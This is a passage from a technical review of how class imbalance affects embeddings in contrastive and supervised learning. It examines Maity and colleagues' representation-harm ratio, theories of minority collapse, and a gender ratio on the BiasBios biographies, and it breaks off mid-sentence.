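The experiment by Maity and colleagues supports the claim that changes in the encoder are partly responsible for allocation harm. They conclude more specifically that representation harm, as measured by the RH ratio, is partly responsible, but their mediator is the whole encoder. Replacing the balanced encoder with an undersampled one changes the distance between automobiles and trucks, but also the spread of each class, the positions of the other classes and the features in the embeddings. The indirect effect includes the consequences of all these changes and, like the RH ratio, any harm from the smaller training set.

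For example, the automobile embeddings could become more scattered without their mean moving closer to the truck mean. More automobiles would then fall on the wrong side of the boundary, which would raise the indirect effect. The automobile embeddings did scatter slightly more in these encoders when automobiles were rare.

D can also fall without reducing a linear probe's accuracy, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. Maity and colleagues discuss a similar mismatch in their study of biographies and suggest that the classifier may use only the features most relevant to the task, while the distance depends on all of them. For example, if automobiles and trucks grew more alike only in their backgrounds, a probe that relied on shape would be just as accurate as before.

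One could test the role of distance by taking the encoder trained with few automobiles and shifting every automobile embedding away from the trucks by the same vector, until the average distance between the two classes matches that in the balanced model. One would then train a new balanced probe on the shifted embeddings. Any accuracy recovered would be the part of the loss due to the position of the class as a whole, and the rest of the loss would come from other changes, such as greater scatter. The shift requires knowing which images are automobiles, so it could diagnose the problem but not fix it.

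### Boosted contrastive learning

Maity and colleagues also tried boosted contrastive learning, a training method designed for rare classes, which gives another test of whether distances and accuracy change together. *Contrastive Learning with Boosted Memorization* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which alters images more strongly if the network is slow to learn them. It needs no labels, because it uses the training loss to estimate which examples are rare.

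The method keeps a running average of each image's loss. After every pass through the data, the new average is 97% of the old one plus 3% of the latest loss. It then converts the average for image i into a score between 0 and 1:

Mᵢ = ½ [(Lᵢ − L̄) / max |L − L̄| + 1]

Here Lᵢ is the running average for image i, L̄ is the mean over all images, and the denominator is the largest deviation from that mean. If the mean is 2.0 and the largest deviation is 0.8, an automobile with an average loss of 2.6 gets a score of 0.875, and a truck with 1.6 gets 0.25. The version that Maity and colleagues used then picks one extra alteration at random, such as a shear or a change in brightness, and applies it to the automobile with probability 87.5% and to the truck with probability 25%. The score also limits how strong the alteration can be. The two copies of the automobile then have less in common, so the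 encoder has to learn features that stay the same under larger changes.

With this method, the RH ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.829 from automobile to truck, and from 0.832 to 0.897 from truck to automobile. The undersampled encoder still lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for automobiles and 3.7 for trucks. Both classes had lost at least 7.9 points under ordinary SimCLR, so the loss shrank by about a third or more for automobiles and by more than half for trucks. The ratio's shortfall from 1 shrank proportionally less, by 22% from automobile to truck and 39% from truck to automobile.

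The evidence that the larger distance caused the higher accuracy is weaker than it looks. Stronger alterations change the embeddings in many ways, and Maity and colleagues ran the method with Zhou and colleagues' code, so other training settings may have differed too. Maity and colleagues also don't specify whether the balanced encoder in these ratios used boosted training. If it did, the denominator changed along with the numerator, so the ratios from the two methods are not on the same scale. This concern is realistic because Zhou and colleagues found that their method also raises accuracy on balanced data, by 1.6 to 1.8 points.

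Zhou and colleagues measured only accuracy. They trained encoders on a version of the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, then trained probes on balanced data. The version of the method that Maity and colleagues used raised accuracy from 44.0% to 46.0% on the rarest third of classes and from 48.7% to 50.5% on the most common third, compared with SimCLR. Rare classes gained only slightly more than common ones, so most of the improvement seems to come from better training in general.

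Their results on photographs of places show why a balanced encoder is a useful baseline for accuracy too. Under SimCLR, classes with fewer than 20 training images reached 35.6% accuracy, while classes with more than 100 reached 31.1%. The rare places were evidently easier to recognise, so comparing rare and common classes within one model would suggest that rarity did no harm. Comparing the same class across two encoders removes this difference in difficulty.

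### What average accuracy hides

These losses seem to conflict with earlier evidence that training without labels works well on imbalanced data. In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) compared supervised training with self-supervised training, the family of label-free methods that includes contrastive learning. They trained encoders on balanced and imbalanced datasets, then trained a balanced probe on each encoder. Their datasets had the same total size, which avoids the size difference in Maity and colleagues' experiment. The table shows results for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with an imbalance ratio of about 250. The self-supervised encoders were trained with MoCo v2, a contrastive method.

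| Training images | Method | Balanced encoder | Imbalanced encoder | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116,000 | Self-supervised | 50.4% | 49.5% | 1.8% |
| 116,000 | Supervised | 54.3% | 52.9% | 2.6% |
| 29,000 | Self-supervised | 37.0% | 36.6% | 1.1% |
| 29,000 | Supervised | 40.5% | 37.3% | 7.9% |

The self-supervised encoders lost less accuracy at both dataset sizes, and the gap was much wider with fewer images. Zhong et al. (2022), in *Is Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning More Robust than Supervised Learning?*, likewise found contrastive learning less sensitive to changes in the training data's distribution.

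Both findings can be true, because the accuracies in the table are averages over all classes. In CIFAR-10, a class that loses 15.5 points lowers the ten-class average by only about 1.6 points if the other nine stay the same. Liu and colleagues found a drop of about that size with SimSiam, from 85.8% when they trained it on 2,525 images per class to 84.3% when they trained it on a dataset of the same size with five classes of 5,000 images and five of 50. If the whole drop fell on the rare classes, they lost 3 points each on average. They may have lost more, since the common classes had about twice as many images as in the balanced dataset and could have gained accuracy.

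Liu and colleagues' explanation for this robustness may also help explain the collapse. They argue that self-supervised encoders learn features from common classes that are not needed to tell those classes apart but are useful for rare ones. To test this, they built images in two halves. In the five common classes, the left half showed the labelled object and the right half was a random piece of another picture. In the five rare classes, with ten images each, the left half was blank and the right half showed the object. They then trained probes on plenty of labelled images from the rare classes. The probe reached 70.1% accuracy on a SimCLR encoder and 44.3% on a supervised one. SimCLR had learned features of the right half from the common classes, even though that half was unrelated to their labels.

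An encoder that represents automobiles with features learned from trucks could likewise keep much of its accuracy on automobiles and still place them close to trucks. The experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the idea that an encoder can borrow features from another class, but they did not measure how this affects the distances between classes.

In *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data*, Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) report an even smaller accuracy loss from imbalance. They drew two training sets of the same expected size from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, one balanced and one with classes planned to range from 1,280 images down to 5. Linear probes on the two SimCLR encoders both reached about 31% accuracy, with a difference of 0.1 points. These accuracies are averages over seven classification tasks, most of them with different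 classes from the training data, so a loss in the rare classes would be even easier to miss than in Liu and colleagues' averages.

Laitenberger and colleagues' own method adds images where the embeddings are sparse. It finds images that lie far from their 100 nearest neighbours, leaves out the most extreme 1%, and uses an image generator to make five variants of each selected image. Training then continues on the larger set, and the cycle repeats. On the imbalanced set, this raised average accuracy by 11.1 points. Because balancing the classes had changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, the gain is very unlikely to come from correcting the imbalance. It more likely comes from the greater number and variety of images and from extra training, since models trained on the enlarged sets also received about 1.5 times as many updates in the main comparisons.

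They examined the embeddings but did not measure the distances between classes. With the encoder frozen, adding the generated images shrank the neighbourhoods of the selected images by 4.7%, compared with 2.4% for similar images that the method had not selected. Some shrinkage was certain, because adding images can only bring an image's nearest neighbours closer. They also measured purity, the share of an image's neighbours that belong to its own class. It fell by 0.6 points around the selected images and by 2.0 points around the others. Purity could show that automobiles were mixing with other classes, but not whether they were mixing with trucks.

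### Accuracy on the rare classes

*Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) comes closer to Maity and colleagues' design because it reports results for the rare classes. Almpanakis and Kreshuk reduced chosen classes in medical image datasets to between 1/2 and 1/25 of their original size. After training, they measured recall (the share of a class's images that the classifier labels correctly) for the reduced classes and for the worst class.

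Their method addresses SimCLR's reliance on batches, which may contain few or no examples of a rare class. Twice in every pass through the data, it embeds the whole dataset and computes a target position for each image, keeping the targets well spread out. Training then pulls each image toward its target. Averaged over batch sizes, this raised recall on the reduced classes over SimCLR by 10.3 points with a linear probe and 10.7 points with a five-nearest-neighbour classifier. In their general tests on two-dimensional biomedical images, the gains were 6.6 points with the linear probe and 10.8 with the nearest-neighbour classifier, so rare classes benefited more than others only under the linear probe.

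The new targets leave the class proportions unchanged, and Almpanakis and Kreshuk stress that their method does not correct the imbalance. Its success suggests that how well an encoder represents rare images depends partly on the range of images each update takes into account, at least when batches are small, and not just on the number of rare images or their share of the data.

Almpanakis and Kreshuk describe the geometry of the embeddings with effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions the embeddings use. A second version of their method sometimes had lower effective rank than the comparison model but equal or higher accuracy, and they conclude that rank alone does not explain performance. Effective rank describes the whole set of embeddings, so it could stay the same while one class moved onto another.

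They did not measure distances between classes, but their experiment would be well suited to doing so. It covers seven levels of undersampling, from mild to severe, and already records recall on the rare classes. Computing D for each pair of classes, with an encoder trained on the full data as the baseline, would show whether distances and recall fall together as a class becomes rarer.

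## Two theoretical models of which classes merge

The CIFAR-10 experiments made one class rare at a time but did not control how similar the classes were. A mathematical model can vary class size and similarity separately, and two such models predict different mergers. In a model of contrastive learning, a rare class merges with a common class that resembles it, whereas in a model of supervised classification, rare classes merge with one another regardless of what they depict.

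Both models leave out the encoder and treat the embedding of each training example as a free vector, chosen to minimize the training loss. The usual justification is that a large enough network can approximate almost any function. Because the models contain no images, the modeler has to specify any similarity between classes.

### Contrastive learning on a random graph

Maity and colleagues represent similarity with a stochastic block model, a random graph whose nodes are grouped into blocks. Each node stands for an example and each block for a class. A link means that two examples are similar, or are altered copies of one image. Block k contains a share π_k of the nodes, and α_kj is the probability of a link between a node in block k and a node in block j.

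They look for the unit-length embeddings that minimise a standard contrastive loss, with linked nodes as the positive pairs. Their theorem states that as the graph grows without limit, all nodes in a block receive the same embedding. The problem then shrinks to choosing one unit vector h_k per block so as to minimise

− Σₖ π_k Σⱼ w_kj (h_k·h_j / τ) + Σₖ π_k log Σⱼ π_j exp(h_k·h_j / τ)

with w_kj = π_j α_kj / Σᵢ π_i α_ki

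The weight w_kj is the fraction of block k's links that lead to block j. The first sum therefore pulls each block toward the blocks it links to, and the second pushes all blocks apart. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The proof assumes that each block's average embedding converges as the block grows, and that every block has some links.

The weights w_kj show why a rare block moves. In an example with three blocks, two nodes have a link with probability 0.5 if they are in the same block, 0.4 if one is in the first block and the other in the second, and 0 otherwise. If all blocks are the same size, 44% of the first block's links lead to the second. If the first block's share of the nodes drops to 1/64 and the other two stay equal in size, 96% do. The rare block has too few members to link to, so nearly all of the pull on it comes from the second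 block.

Maity and colleagues solved the reduced problem for this arrangement of blocks. At a link probability of 0.4, the first two blocks become identical once the first block's share falls below 2⁻⁶, or about 1.6%. At a link probability of 0.1, the two blocks do not merge even when the first block is much rarer.

The fraction of links alone can't explain this difference, because at a link probability of 0.1 it still reaches 86% when the share is 1/64. The rest of the explanation is the second block's pull on the first. When the first block's share approaches zero, the second and third blocks move to opposite points, since no links join them. Let c be the cosine between the first and second blocks, so that the cosine between the first and third is −c. Collecting the terms that involve the first block, and dividing by its share, leaves

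f(c) = −(1 + α₁₂/α₂₂) c/τ + log cosh(c/τ) + cosh(c/τ) / cosh(1/τ)

The 1 in the brackets comes from the first block's own links, and α₁₂/α₂₂ comes from the second block's links back to it. The other two terms are the repulsion. This function is convex, so the blocks merge exactly when its slope at c = 1 is zero or negative, which means

α₁₂/α₂₂ ≥ 2 tanh(1/τ) − 1

This condition follows from the reduced objective, although it is not in the paper. At a temperature of 1, the right-hand side is about 0.52. With the illustrative value of 0.5 for links inside a block, the left-hand side is 0.8 for the stronger link and 0.2 for the weaker one, so only the strongly linked blocks merge. At a temperature of 0.5, the right-hand side rises to 0.93, so two blocks merge only if links between them are almost as common as links inside the larger one.

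Without a link between the first two blocks, the same function has no pull toward the second block. The repulsion from the two large blocks then balances at c = 0, so the rare block ends up at right angles to both. Rarity alone therefore does not cause a merger in this model. Even a weak link adds a pull toward the second block, so the cosine should be above zero. Maity and colleagues instead describe it as less than zero at a link probability of 0.1, which may be a slip for "less than one".

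### The simulated ratios

Maity and colleagues also simulated a small graph with three blocks, reducing the first from 64 nodes to 16 and then to 4. Again, only the first two blocks had links with each other. The table gives the average cosines they found and the distances and RH ratios calculated from them.

| Nodes in the first block | Cosine, blocks 1 and 2 | Distance | RH ratio | Cosine, blocks 2 and 3 |
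|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1 | −0.87 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.63 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 | −1.00 |

The paper prints ratios of 0.48 and 0.35. The second is right, but 0.48 is the distance in the balanced graph. The first ratio should be 0.30/0.48, or 0.63. The printed figure makes the first cut look much more damaging than it was. With the correct figure, each fourfold cut lowers the ratio by roughly the same amount.

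These ratios are easier to interpret than those for photographs, where spread within each class adds to the distance. Nodes within each block had almost identical embeddings, so a ratio of 0.35 means the squared gap between the two blocks shrank by about 65%. The ratio would reach zero if the blocks merged.

The CIFAR-10 results in this report do not test the prediction in the last column. The second and third blocks, both common, moved apart when the first became rare. The equivalent in CIFAR-10 would be a larger distance between trucks and horses in the encoder trained with few automobiles, which could be computed from the existing encoders.

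The model fits the direction of the CIFAR-10 results better than their size. Each rare class had a share of about 0.11%, far below 2⁻⁶. If automobiles were linked to trucks as strongly as the first block is to the second at a probability of 0.4, the model predicts that the two classes would merge and no probe could tell them apart. But a probe with plenty of labels lost at most 15.5 percentage points on any of the six rare classes. Either the links between real classes are weaker, or real encoders keep differences that the model leaves out.

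It is also unclear what a link between an automobile and a truck would represent, since SimCLR never makes a positive pair from two different images. The link probability has to represent something less direct, such as crops of both vehicles that show only a wheel. Maity and colleagues choose the link probabilities rather than estimating them from images, so the model explains how a rare class could move toward a particular class but does not predict how far it will move.

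They draw two remedies from the model. One gives rare classes more weight in the loss, which acts like a larger π_k, and the other cuts links between classes. Both require class labels, which contrastive learning is supposed to do without.

### The equal-angle ideal and minority collapse

*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) studies supervised classifiers. The last layer has one vector w_k for each class and assigns an input with embedding h to the class with the largest product w_k·h. The layer-peeled model keeps this last layer and lets the embeddings beneath it vary freely. It minimises cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, with separate limits on the average squared lengths of the classifier vectors and the embeddings. These limits play the role of weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights.

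With equal class sizes, every solution shows neural collapse, the equal-angle arrangement that Papyan and colleagues had observed in trained networks. Every pair of the K classes has a cosine of −1/(K − 1), and each class's embeddings point in the same direction as its classifier vector. No equal-angle arrangement can have a lower cosine. If every pair of K unit vectors has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1). Fang and colleagues prove that a supervised contrastive loss leads to the same arrangement of embeddings.

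The symmetry disappears when class sizes differ. Fang and colleagues considered a group of common classes, all the same size, and a group of rare classes, all the same smaller size. As the imbalance ratio increased, the angles between the rare classes' classifier vectors shrank, and above a certain ratio the vectors became identical. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. The network then gives all the rare classes the same probability for any input. The researchers found the threshold numerically, and proved only that the vectors converge as the ratio goes to infinity.

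The rare classes merge because the total length is limited. Common classes contribute most of the loss, so using the length to separate them from each other reduces the loss most. Separating the rare classes would use some of that length and reduce the loss on only a few examples.

Fang and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with VGG13, a standard image network. Seven classes kept all 5,000 images and the other three had fewer. The average cosine between the three rare classes' vectors rose with the imbalance ratio and reached 1 near the ratio the model predicted. With stronger weight decay, it reached 1 at a lower ratio. The agreement is impressive, although Fang and colleagues helped it by setting the model's two length limits from the trained networks. ResNet-18 was harder to collapse. With seven common classes, its cosine reached 1 at a ratio of 5,000, which leaves one image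 in each rare class.

Another of their experiments helps separate the effect of having few images from the effect of being a small share of the data. They kept five images in each rare CIFAR-10 class, or six for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing photographs. They then compared training sets in which the common classes had the same number of images as the rare ones with sets in which they had 1,000 times as many. Accuracy on the rare classes was worse when the common classes were larger, so a small share can do harm by itself, at least in a supervised network. The experiment does not show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the embeddings, because the imbalance also affected the classifier vectors.

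Repeating the rare images during training can improve accuracy on the rare classes. On Fashion-MNIST with three common classes, it raised VGG11's accuracy on them from 15.3% to 41.1%. Repeating the images 1,000 times, which makes the classes equal in size, never gave the best accuracy, although it spread the classifier vectors furthest apart. Better-separated classifier vectors therefore don't guarantee better accuracy, just as a higher RH ratio doesn't guarantee a better probe.

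### Where the threshold lies

Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, found the exact threshold for a close relative of this model, which replaces the limits on length with penalties. Let there be k_A common classes of size n_A and k_B rare classes of size n_B, and let λ be the geometric mean of the penalties on the classifier vectors and the embeddings. The rare classes collapse if the imbalance ratio satisfies

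n_A/n_B ≥ (1/k_A) [1/(λ√n_B) − k_B]

With five common classes, five rare classes of 100 images each, and λ = 0.005, the formula predicts that collapse begins at a ratio of 3, when each common class has 300 images. With three common classes and seven rare ones, it predicts that collapse begins at 433 images. Hong and Ling trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in both settings and found that minority collapse began where the formula predicts. Both thresholds are far below the ratio of 5,000 for the other ResNet-18. The imbalance ratio at which collapse begins therefore differs between networks, and the penalties matter at least as much as the ratio.

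In terms of the total number of examples N, the condition is N ≥ √n_B / λ. Both settings above reach it at 2,000 images. Doubling every class at fixed λ doubles N but raises √n_B by only 41%, so collecting more data in the same proportions makes collapse more likely. This happens because the penalty is a sum over all embeddings, while the loss is an average. Hong and Ling also examined the case where λ shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With a fixed imbalance ratio, the solution then slowly returns to equal angles as the dataset grows.

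This difference in scaling also explains an apparent conflict. Fang and colleagues warn that lowering the weight decay can't remove minority collapse, because a larger imbalance ratio can still cause it. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) found in *Imbalance Trouble* that minority collapse does not occur at any finite ratio when regularisation, the general term for such penalties, is weak. Thrampoulidis and colleagues apply the penalty to the total loss, whereas Fang and colleagues and Hong and Ling average the loss over examples. Under Hong and Ling's condition, collapse requires a penalty of at least √n_B when the total loss is used. Every class has at least one example, so a penalty below 1 never causes collapse, however many common examples there are. This agrees with Thrampoulidis and colleagues' result, which covers penalties below 1/2.

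They also point out that minority collapse is incompatible with perfect training accuracy, since a network that can't tell the rare classes apart must mislabel some of their examples. An encoder that makes no training errors has therefore avoided minority collapse in this strict sense, but its rare classes could still be poorly separated on new images.

In Hong and Ling's solution, just past the threshold, all rare classes share one output that differs from those of the common classes, so the output still identifies an image as belonging to some rare class. With a stronger penalty, the embeddings of the rare classes shrink to the zero vector, which has no direction, so its cosine with anything is undefined. Real embeddings would be very short but not exactly zero, and small random differences could then determine their cosines. A study that reports only cosine distances would miss this shrinkage,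 which is easy to detect from the embeddings' lengths.

### Class means and classifier vectors

Minority collapse describes classifier vectors, whereas the RH ratio measures embeddings. Classifier vectors and embeddings have the same geometry when classes are balanced, but they can behave very differently when classes are imbalanced.

Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, restrict the embeddings to non-negative numbers, as many image networks do. They prove that the class means are then at right angles at any level of imbalance, up to a threshold, so the cosine distance between any two classes is 1, even if one is rare, and the RH ratio is also 1. The classifier vectors of the rare classes still move closer together. If a class has N²λ²K/(K − 1) examples or fewer, its mean is the zero vector,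 and all such classes share one classifier vector. In Hong and Ling's examples, this threshold is about 111 images, compared with 100 in their model.

Under weak regularisation, the embeddings and classifier vectors can even move in opposite directions. Thrampoulidis and colleagues give formulas for this case and illustrate them with two common classes of 50 examples each and two rare classes of 5 each. Applying the formulas to this example gives these cosines, which would all be −0.33 if the classes were the same size.

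| Pair of classes | Class means | Classifier vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Two common | −0.19 | −0.46 |
| Common and rare | −0.27 | −0.38 |
| Two rare | −0.65 | 0.08 |

The two rare classes have the closest classifier vectors but the most distant means, so inferring the positions of the embeddings from the classifier would give the opposite of the correct result. In the same table, the distance between a rare class and a common one is 1.27, compared with 1.33 in the balanced case. The RH ratio is therefore 0.95, even though the model contains no similarity between classes. A ratio slightly below 1 could thus be an effect of class size alone. This effect would be the same for every common class, so control pairs of unrelated classes would reveal it.

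Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained networks on three image datasets and found that the networks came closer to this geometry than to the equal-angle one. The fit was worse under stronger imbalance. It was also worse for embeddings than for classifier vectors, so the column for class means is the less reliable of the two.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) report measurements in *All-around Neural Collapse for Imbalanced Classification* that seem to contradict it. They trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100 and found smaller angles between rare classes than between common ones, for both class means and classifier vectors. They conclude that the means of rare classes get squeezed together too.

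But they measured the angles from the average of all training examples, which lies close to the common classes. That choice can produce the same pattern without any squeezing. Suppose ten class means have equal length and are at right angles to each other, and seven of the classes make up almost all of the data. Measured from the average of all examples, the cosine between two rare classes is 0.125, an angle of 83 degrees, and the cosine between two common classes is −0.167, an angle of 100 degrees. Measured from the plain average of the ten class means, every pair has the same cosine of −0.111. Some of the squeezing that Zhang and colleagues report may be real, but telling how much would require comparing the angles measured from each centre.

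### Similarity or size

| | Contrastive model | Layer-peeled model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No labels | Labels |
| What merges | Embeddings of a rare class and a common one | Classifier vectors of rare classes |
| What selects the partner | Links, which stand for similarity | Small class size |
| Pair to measure | Rare class and its neighbour | Two rare classes |

The CIFAR-10 pairs, such as automobiles and trucks, fit the first model in that similar classes moved together. They aren't evidence against the second, because each encoder had only one rare class and minority collapse needs at least two. The models also describe different kinds of training, so both could be right.

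An experiment with two unrelated rare classes would distinguish the two models. If an encoder were trained with few examples of automobiles and deer, the first model predicts that automobiles would approach trucks and deer would approach horses. The second predicts that automobiles and deer would approach each other. Two similar rare classes, such as automobiles and trucks, would be a poor choice because their similarity and their small size would both favour merging them. Datasets with many rare classes, which are common in practice, inherently have this problem.

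### Equal angles as a target

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, try to restore the symmetrical, equal-angle arrangement when imbalance breaks it. They prove that all classes have the same average loss in this arrangement, and that a network whose class losses stay unequal can't converge to it. They therefore choose class weights that make the weighted losses equal. On a 100-class CIFAR dataset with an imbalance ratio of 100, their method reached 47.9% accuracy, compared with 41.6% for ordinary training and 45.4% for the best other weighting method they tested.

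The theorem supports the weights less directly than this suggests. In its simplest form, the formula weights each class by the average loss divided by that class's own loss, so a class with twice the average loss gets a weight of one half. This makes the weighted losses equal, but it also reduces how much training focuses on the classes with high loss. A second factor works in the other direction by giving more weight to classes that appear in few batches. The accuracy gain comes from both factors together, so it is not clear evidence that equal losses are the right goal.

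Hwang, Hur and Kim (2026), in *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal*, accept the ideal of equal angles between classes but reject the ideal of each class shrinking to a point. In their model of the error on new images, spreading a class out brings it closer to the decision boundary but makes the estimate of its position less noisy. The noise matters more when a class has few examples, so under certain conditions any class below a threshold size does best with some spread, and rarer classes need more. This conclusion depends on their assumption that spread reduces the noise, which they take from earlier theory and do not prove for trained networks.

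Hwang and colleagues' training method leaves rare classes more spread out and requires a wider safety margin for them. On the same kind of CIFAR dataset, with a larger network than Wang and colleagues used, it reached 54.7% accuracy, compared with 53.4% for the best earlier method they compared. Accuracy on the rarest classes was 31.7%, slightly below the earlier method's 32.6%. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of about one point are weak evidence. Rare classes had 1.76 times the spread of common ones, up from 1.33 times without the new margin. Hwang and colleagues measured this on test images, so part of the spread could be because the encoder had seen too few examples of rare classes to place new ones accurately.

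Their proposal would make average cosine distance harder to use, because that distance depends on the spread within each class as well as the angle between classes. If automobiles and trucks are less than 90 degrees apart, spreading out the automobile embeddings would raise the RH ratio even if the angle between the two classes stayed the same.

Both proposals assume that all pairs of classes should be equally far apart. That may be a sensible target for a classifier, where the only aim is to keep the labels distinct, but it is impossible when K classes are embedded in fewer than K − 1 dimensions. Hwang and colleagues had to drop it for a dataset of 8,142 species because their embeddings had only 2,048 dimensions.

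Equal angles would be a misleading baseline for contrastive embeddings. For three classes, equal angles give an ideal cosine of −0.5 and an ideal distance of 1.5. In Maity and colleagues' simulated graph, the two linked blocks were only 0.48 apart, or 32% of the ideal, when all blocks were the same size. By that standard, they would have counted as severely collapsed before either became rare.

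## Biographies by occupation and gender, where no balanced model exists

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Maity and colleagues set the class sizes themselves, so they could train a balanced model for comparison. But much of the appeal of contrastive learning is that developers can apply it to data from the web, where nobody sets the class sizes. For their second study, Maity and colleagues used a collection of online biographies and replaced the balanced model with a comparison inside a single encoder, which also changes what the metric measures.

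### The biographies and the encoder

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the BiasBios collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by a phrase like "is a registered nurse", and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. The collection has 397,340 biographies in English. The largest class is professors, with 118,400, and the smallest is rappers, with 1,406, an imbalance ratio of 84. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, and acknowledge that this leaves out people who are neither men nor women. Most occupations are also unbalanced by gender. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and about 85% of the paralegals.

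Maity and colleagues took BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text, and trained it further on the biographies with SimCSE, the text counterpart of SimCLR. SimCSE embeds each text twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and treats the two embeddings as a positive pair. They computed all distances on a quarter of the biographies, held out from training.

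They considered it infeasible to create a balanced dataset from these biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues had made a balanced subset for another purpose, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations. But it holds only 42,000 biographies, about a sixth of their training data, and it leaves out paralegals because the training data includes only about 150 male ones. Even perfectly balanced biographies would not have produced a balanced model, because BERT had already learned about nurses and surgeons from general text.

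### A ratio inside one encoder

Without a second model, Maity and colleagues compared two distances in the same one:

GRH(l,m) = D(l_g, m_g) / D(l_g, l_g')

Here g is the minority gender in occupation l, g' is the other gender, and l_g is the set of biographies of people of gender g in occupation l. D is still the average cosine distance. For surgeons and dentists, the numerator is the distance from female surgeons to female dentists, and the denominator is the distance from female surgeons to male surgeons. This gender ratio compares two pairs of groups within one encoder, whereas the RH ratio compared one pair of classes across two encoders.

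A value below 1 means that female surgeons are closer, on average, to women in the other occupation than to men in their own. Maity and colleagues call the ratio "gender representation harm" and expect it to exceed 1 for any two different occupations if there is no such harm. They highlight these exceptions:

| Occupation | Minority gender | Compared with | GRH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | Female | Paralegal | 0.94 |
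| Surgeon | Female | Dentist | 0.95 |
| Architect | Female | Interior designer | 0.95 |
| Chiropractor | Female | Personal trainer | 0.96 |
| Physician | Male | Surgeon | 0.96 |
| Nurse | Male | Dentist | 0.97 |

The differences are small, and they come from one trained encoder, so the variation between training runs is unknown. If runs vary about as much as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, 0.94 is clearly below 1, but 0.97 may not be. The examples are also a selection from 756 ordered pairs of occupations.

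Male models, female journalists and male teachers have ratios below 1 with many occupations at once, which Maity and colleagues describe as collapse onto several occupations. A simpler explanation is that these groups are unusually far from the other gender in their own occupation. That distance is the denominator of every ratio for the group, so a large value lowers all of them, even if the group is not especially close to any other occupation.

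### What a ratio below 1 can mean

An example with invented numbers shows that the ratio is a poor measure of collapse. Suppose embeddings have length one, so D is one minus the dot product of the two group means, as in the CIFAR-10 section. Let the first coordinate of each mean represent what surgeons and dentists have in common, the second the difference between the two occupations, and the third the difference between women and men. The table compares two possible encoders.

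| | Strong gender signal | Collapsed female surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of female surgeons | (0.7, 0.1, 0.15) | (0.7, −0.1, 0.05) |
| Mean of male surgeons | (0.7, 0.1, −0.15) | (0.7, 0.1, −0.05) |
| Mean of female dentists | (0.7, −0.1, 0.15) | (0.7, −0.1, 0.05) |
| Mean of male dentists | (0.7, −0.1, −0.15) | (0.7, −0.1, −0.05) |
| Female surgeons to female dentists | 0.4975 | 0.4975 |
| Female surgeons to male surgeons | 0.5225 | 0.5225 |
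| GRH for female surgeons | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Same ratio for male surgeons | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Both encoders give a ratio of 0.95. With the first, the occupations are equally far apart for women and men, and no group has moved toward another. The ratio is below 1 only because the gap between the genders (0.3) is wider than the gap between the occupations (0.2). With the second, female surgeons have the same mean embedding as female dentists, so the means have collapsed completely.

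The last row of the table distinguishes the two explanations. If gender is a strong feature of all the embeddings, male surgeons should also be closer to male dentists than to female surgeons. If only the female surgeons have moved, the ratio for men should be nearer to 1. Maity and colleagues report the ratio only for the minority gender in each occupation, but they could compute it for the majority gender from the same embeddings, without further training.

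The example also shows why 1 is a questionable threshold. If the gender signal stays fixed, the ratio falls as two occupations become more alike, and some of these occupations overlap. A surgeon is a kind of physician, so a ratio of 0.96 between male physicians and surgeons could reflect how similar the jobs are and a moderate gender signal, rather than a stereotype about men in medicine.

Differences in spread can produce the same value, because D includes half of the average distance within each group. The spread of the female surgeons contributes equally to the numerator and the denominator, but the numerator also includes the spread of the female dentists, and the denominator that of the male surgeons. If the distances are around 0.5 and the gaps between the means are equal, the ratio falls to 0.95 when the average distance within the female dentists is 0.05 lower than within the male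 surgeons. This might happen because dentists write more uniform biographies.

Men and women in the same occupation may also describe different work. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles from the biographies, then trained classifiers to predict gender on the subset balanced by gender and occupation. The classifiers were right for 65.5% to 68.2% of people, compared with 50% for guessing. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that men and women may present themselves differently or specialise in different areas. If so, part of the distance between female and male surgeons reflects real differences in the biographies' content.

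Another of their experiments suggests a better baseline. They removed first names and swapped the other gender indicators in each biography, such as "she" for "he", and checked whether the predicted occupation changed. It did for 4.6% to 12.2% of biographies, depending on the type of classifier. One could make the same swap and measure how far each biography's embedding moves. That distance would show how much of the separation between female and male surgeons comes from the swapped words.

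None of these explanations requires women to be rare among surgeons, and the gender ratio does not show whether rarity matters. One test would be to train two encoders on the same number of biographies, one with equal numbers of male and female surgeons and the other with the original proportions. Both would start from BERT, so the comparison would isolate the effect of the biographies.

### Errors in predicting occupations

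To see whether the distances corresponded to errors, Maity and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict occupations from the embeddings. They defined gender allocation harm as a difference between two error rates:

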